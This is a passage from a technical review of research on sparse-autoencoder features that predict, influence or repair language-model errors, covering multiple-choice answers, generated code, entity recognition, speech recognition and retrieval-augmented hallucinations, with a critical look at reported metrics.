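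A feature with a high artifact score can still help predict errors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the right option is A and incorrectly when it is D. A feature that tracked these errors perfectly would change with the letter and the answer order, so it would get a high artifact score. The test removes features that are unlikely to represent knowledge of the subject, including some that may predict real failures.

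The token position at which the adapted HalluSAE selected its features may also have mattered. It used the last prompt token, where information about letters is likely to be prominent. The probes in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* could identify the content of the chosen option just after the last option, but its letter only near the point where the model answers.

The filter left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates at the positions a deployed predictor could use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the 300 with the strongest evidence, then chose 55 by their estimated effect on the answer. Even among these 55, 26 had labels linking them to an artifact or to a recognisable topic or format.

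### Single features for failed code and unfamiliar names

A weak predictor of errors can still have a high F1 score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) had Gemma-2-2B solve short Python problems and counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests. They searched all 26 layers for the single SAE feature that best predicted failure, using activations from just before the model began to write. They describe this feature as a reliable error alarm, but its AUC on new problems was only about 0.6, despite an F1 score of 0.821.

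The feature's F1 score is high mainly because most of the programs were wrong. The published percentages fit a test set of 272 incorrect and 116 correct programs. On that set, flagging every program would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's. The feature's reported precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 imply that it flagged almost every program, 268 of the 272 incorrect ones and 113 of the 116 correct ones.

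Tahimic and Cheng also report that the F1 score rose to 0.986 when they made the model's sampling more random. More random sampling usually produces more broken programs, which alone raises the F1 score of a predictor that flags nearly every program. The AUC of about 0.6 is a better guide to what the feature detects. They did not compare the feature with a probe on the raw activations at the same position.

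Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that mark gaps in a model's knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. These labels come from the model's own errors, but they apply to entities rather than individual answers. Dropping the intermediate cases also makes the two groups easier to separate.

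Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse, at the last token of the name. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown entities across all four entity types. One was active on invented variants of familiar names, such as a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were active more often on these.

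These features are easier to interpret than most of the error predictors described so far, because "the model does not recognise this name" is a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The difference in activation rates does not show whether a feature separates the two groups as well as a linear probe would. The features also cannot detect mistakes about entities the model does recognise.

### Predicting, influencing and repairing an error

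A feature predicts errors if its activation differs between wrong and right answers. It influences answers if changing its activation changes which answer the model assigns the highest probability. That change repairs errors only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. GPT-2 small's "keys" feature predicted failure well, but removing it did not make the model more accurate.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested influence and repair by editing one feature at a time. At each token in the chosen part of the prompt, they replaced the residual stream vector $r$ with

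$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d,$$

where $a$ is the feature's current activation, $d$ is its decoder direction and $\tau$ is the activation they wanted. They tried five values of $\tau$: zero, the feature's average, and its current value plus one, two or four standard deviations. For each feature, they used up to ten test prompts on which it was most active. The table gives the results of editing features in the question and the answer options.

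| Outcome | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers made wrong | 0.158% | 0.089% |

Editing the selected features corrected wrong answers in only 35 of about 18,500 attempts (0.189%). Editing random features corrected fewer, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points for the difference. Each pair of a feature and a prompt had five edits, and the 35 corrections came from 14 pairs. Editing the selected features also made 36 right answers wrong.

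Corrections were rare partly because the edits were small. In more than nine out of ten wrong answers, the model gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. The correct letter had at most 30%, so the margin was at most $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.85. An average change of 0.187 is too small to reverse such an answer, even in the right direction.

Changes towards and away from the correct answer also nearly cancelled out, averaging +0.002 for edits in the question and −0.005 for edits in the options. When the template or answer order changed, the selected features were not clearly more likely than random ones to keep the same direction of effect. Only 51.8% of pairs showed a larger change in the margin with every stronger increase in the feature's activation. A developer therefore could not set one of these features to a fixed value and expect more correct answers.

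The adapted HalluSAE features had far more influence, changing the margin at the last prompt token by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random features. But they corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, about the same as the random features' 0.35%. The typical HalluSAE feature was also active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the typical random feature, so the two groups differed in more than how they were chosen.

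In the code experiments, too, the model needed a feature's direction to write working code, but strengthening the feature did not improve the code overall. Tahimic and Cheng amplified a feature that was more often active before correct programs. This fixed 4.0% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.7% of the correct ones. Given the size of the test set, that would be 11 programs fixed and 17 broken. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the feature's direction, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for a control feature.

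Ferrando and colleagues amplified features that influence whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answers a question but do not supply missing facts. Amplifying the feature for unknown entities prevented errors by making the model refuse nearly all questions about unfamiliar names, but it also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the feature for known entities made the model invent facts about a player who did not exist.

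A feature that predicts errors may even reduce them when amplified. One of Xiong and colleagues' features in Llama-3.1-8B was active just before unsupported numbers, such as an age that the documents did not mention. When they set the feature to zero at the end of the phrase "at the age of", the model still invented an age, but when they set it to a high value, the model wrote "an unspecified age". They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that the detail may be unsupported. They report only a few such examples, but these show why removing the feature that best predicts an error may be the wrong way to prevent it.

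Aparin and colleagues reported the largest apparent repair, which was in speech recognition. Steering 25 SAE features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small reduced the share of non-speech clips that passed its filter from 72.6% to 14.1%. Adding a direction calculated from the raw activations at the same layer reduced it only to 65.6%. SAE steering made English transcripts slightly worse, but the character error rate rose from 22% to 79% on one set of Chinese speech and from 27% to 93% on another. Steering the first layer instead reduced the share of non-speech clips that passed the filter to 0.9%, but it did so by breaking the recogniser, whose word error rate on English speech rose above 100%.

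Xiong and colleagues had some success correcting answers without editing activations. They told Llama2-7B that its answer contained hallucinations and asked for a revision. Human reviewers found unsupported claims in 32 of 45 original answers and 28 of the revised ones. When the request also listed the phrases on which RAGLens's features were most active, the number fell to 25. The experiment did not test phrases chosen by a linear probe or at random, so it is unclear how much of that further improvement depended on the SAE.
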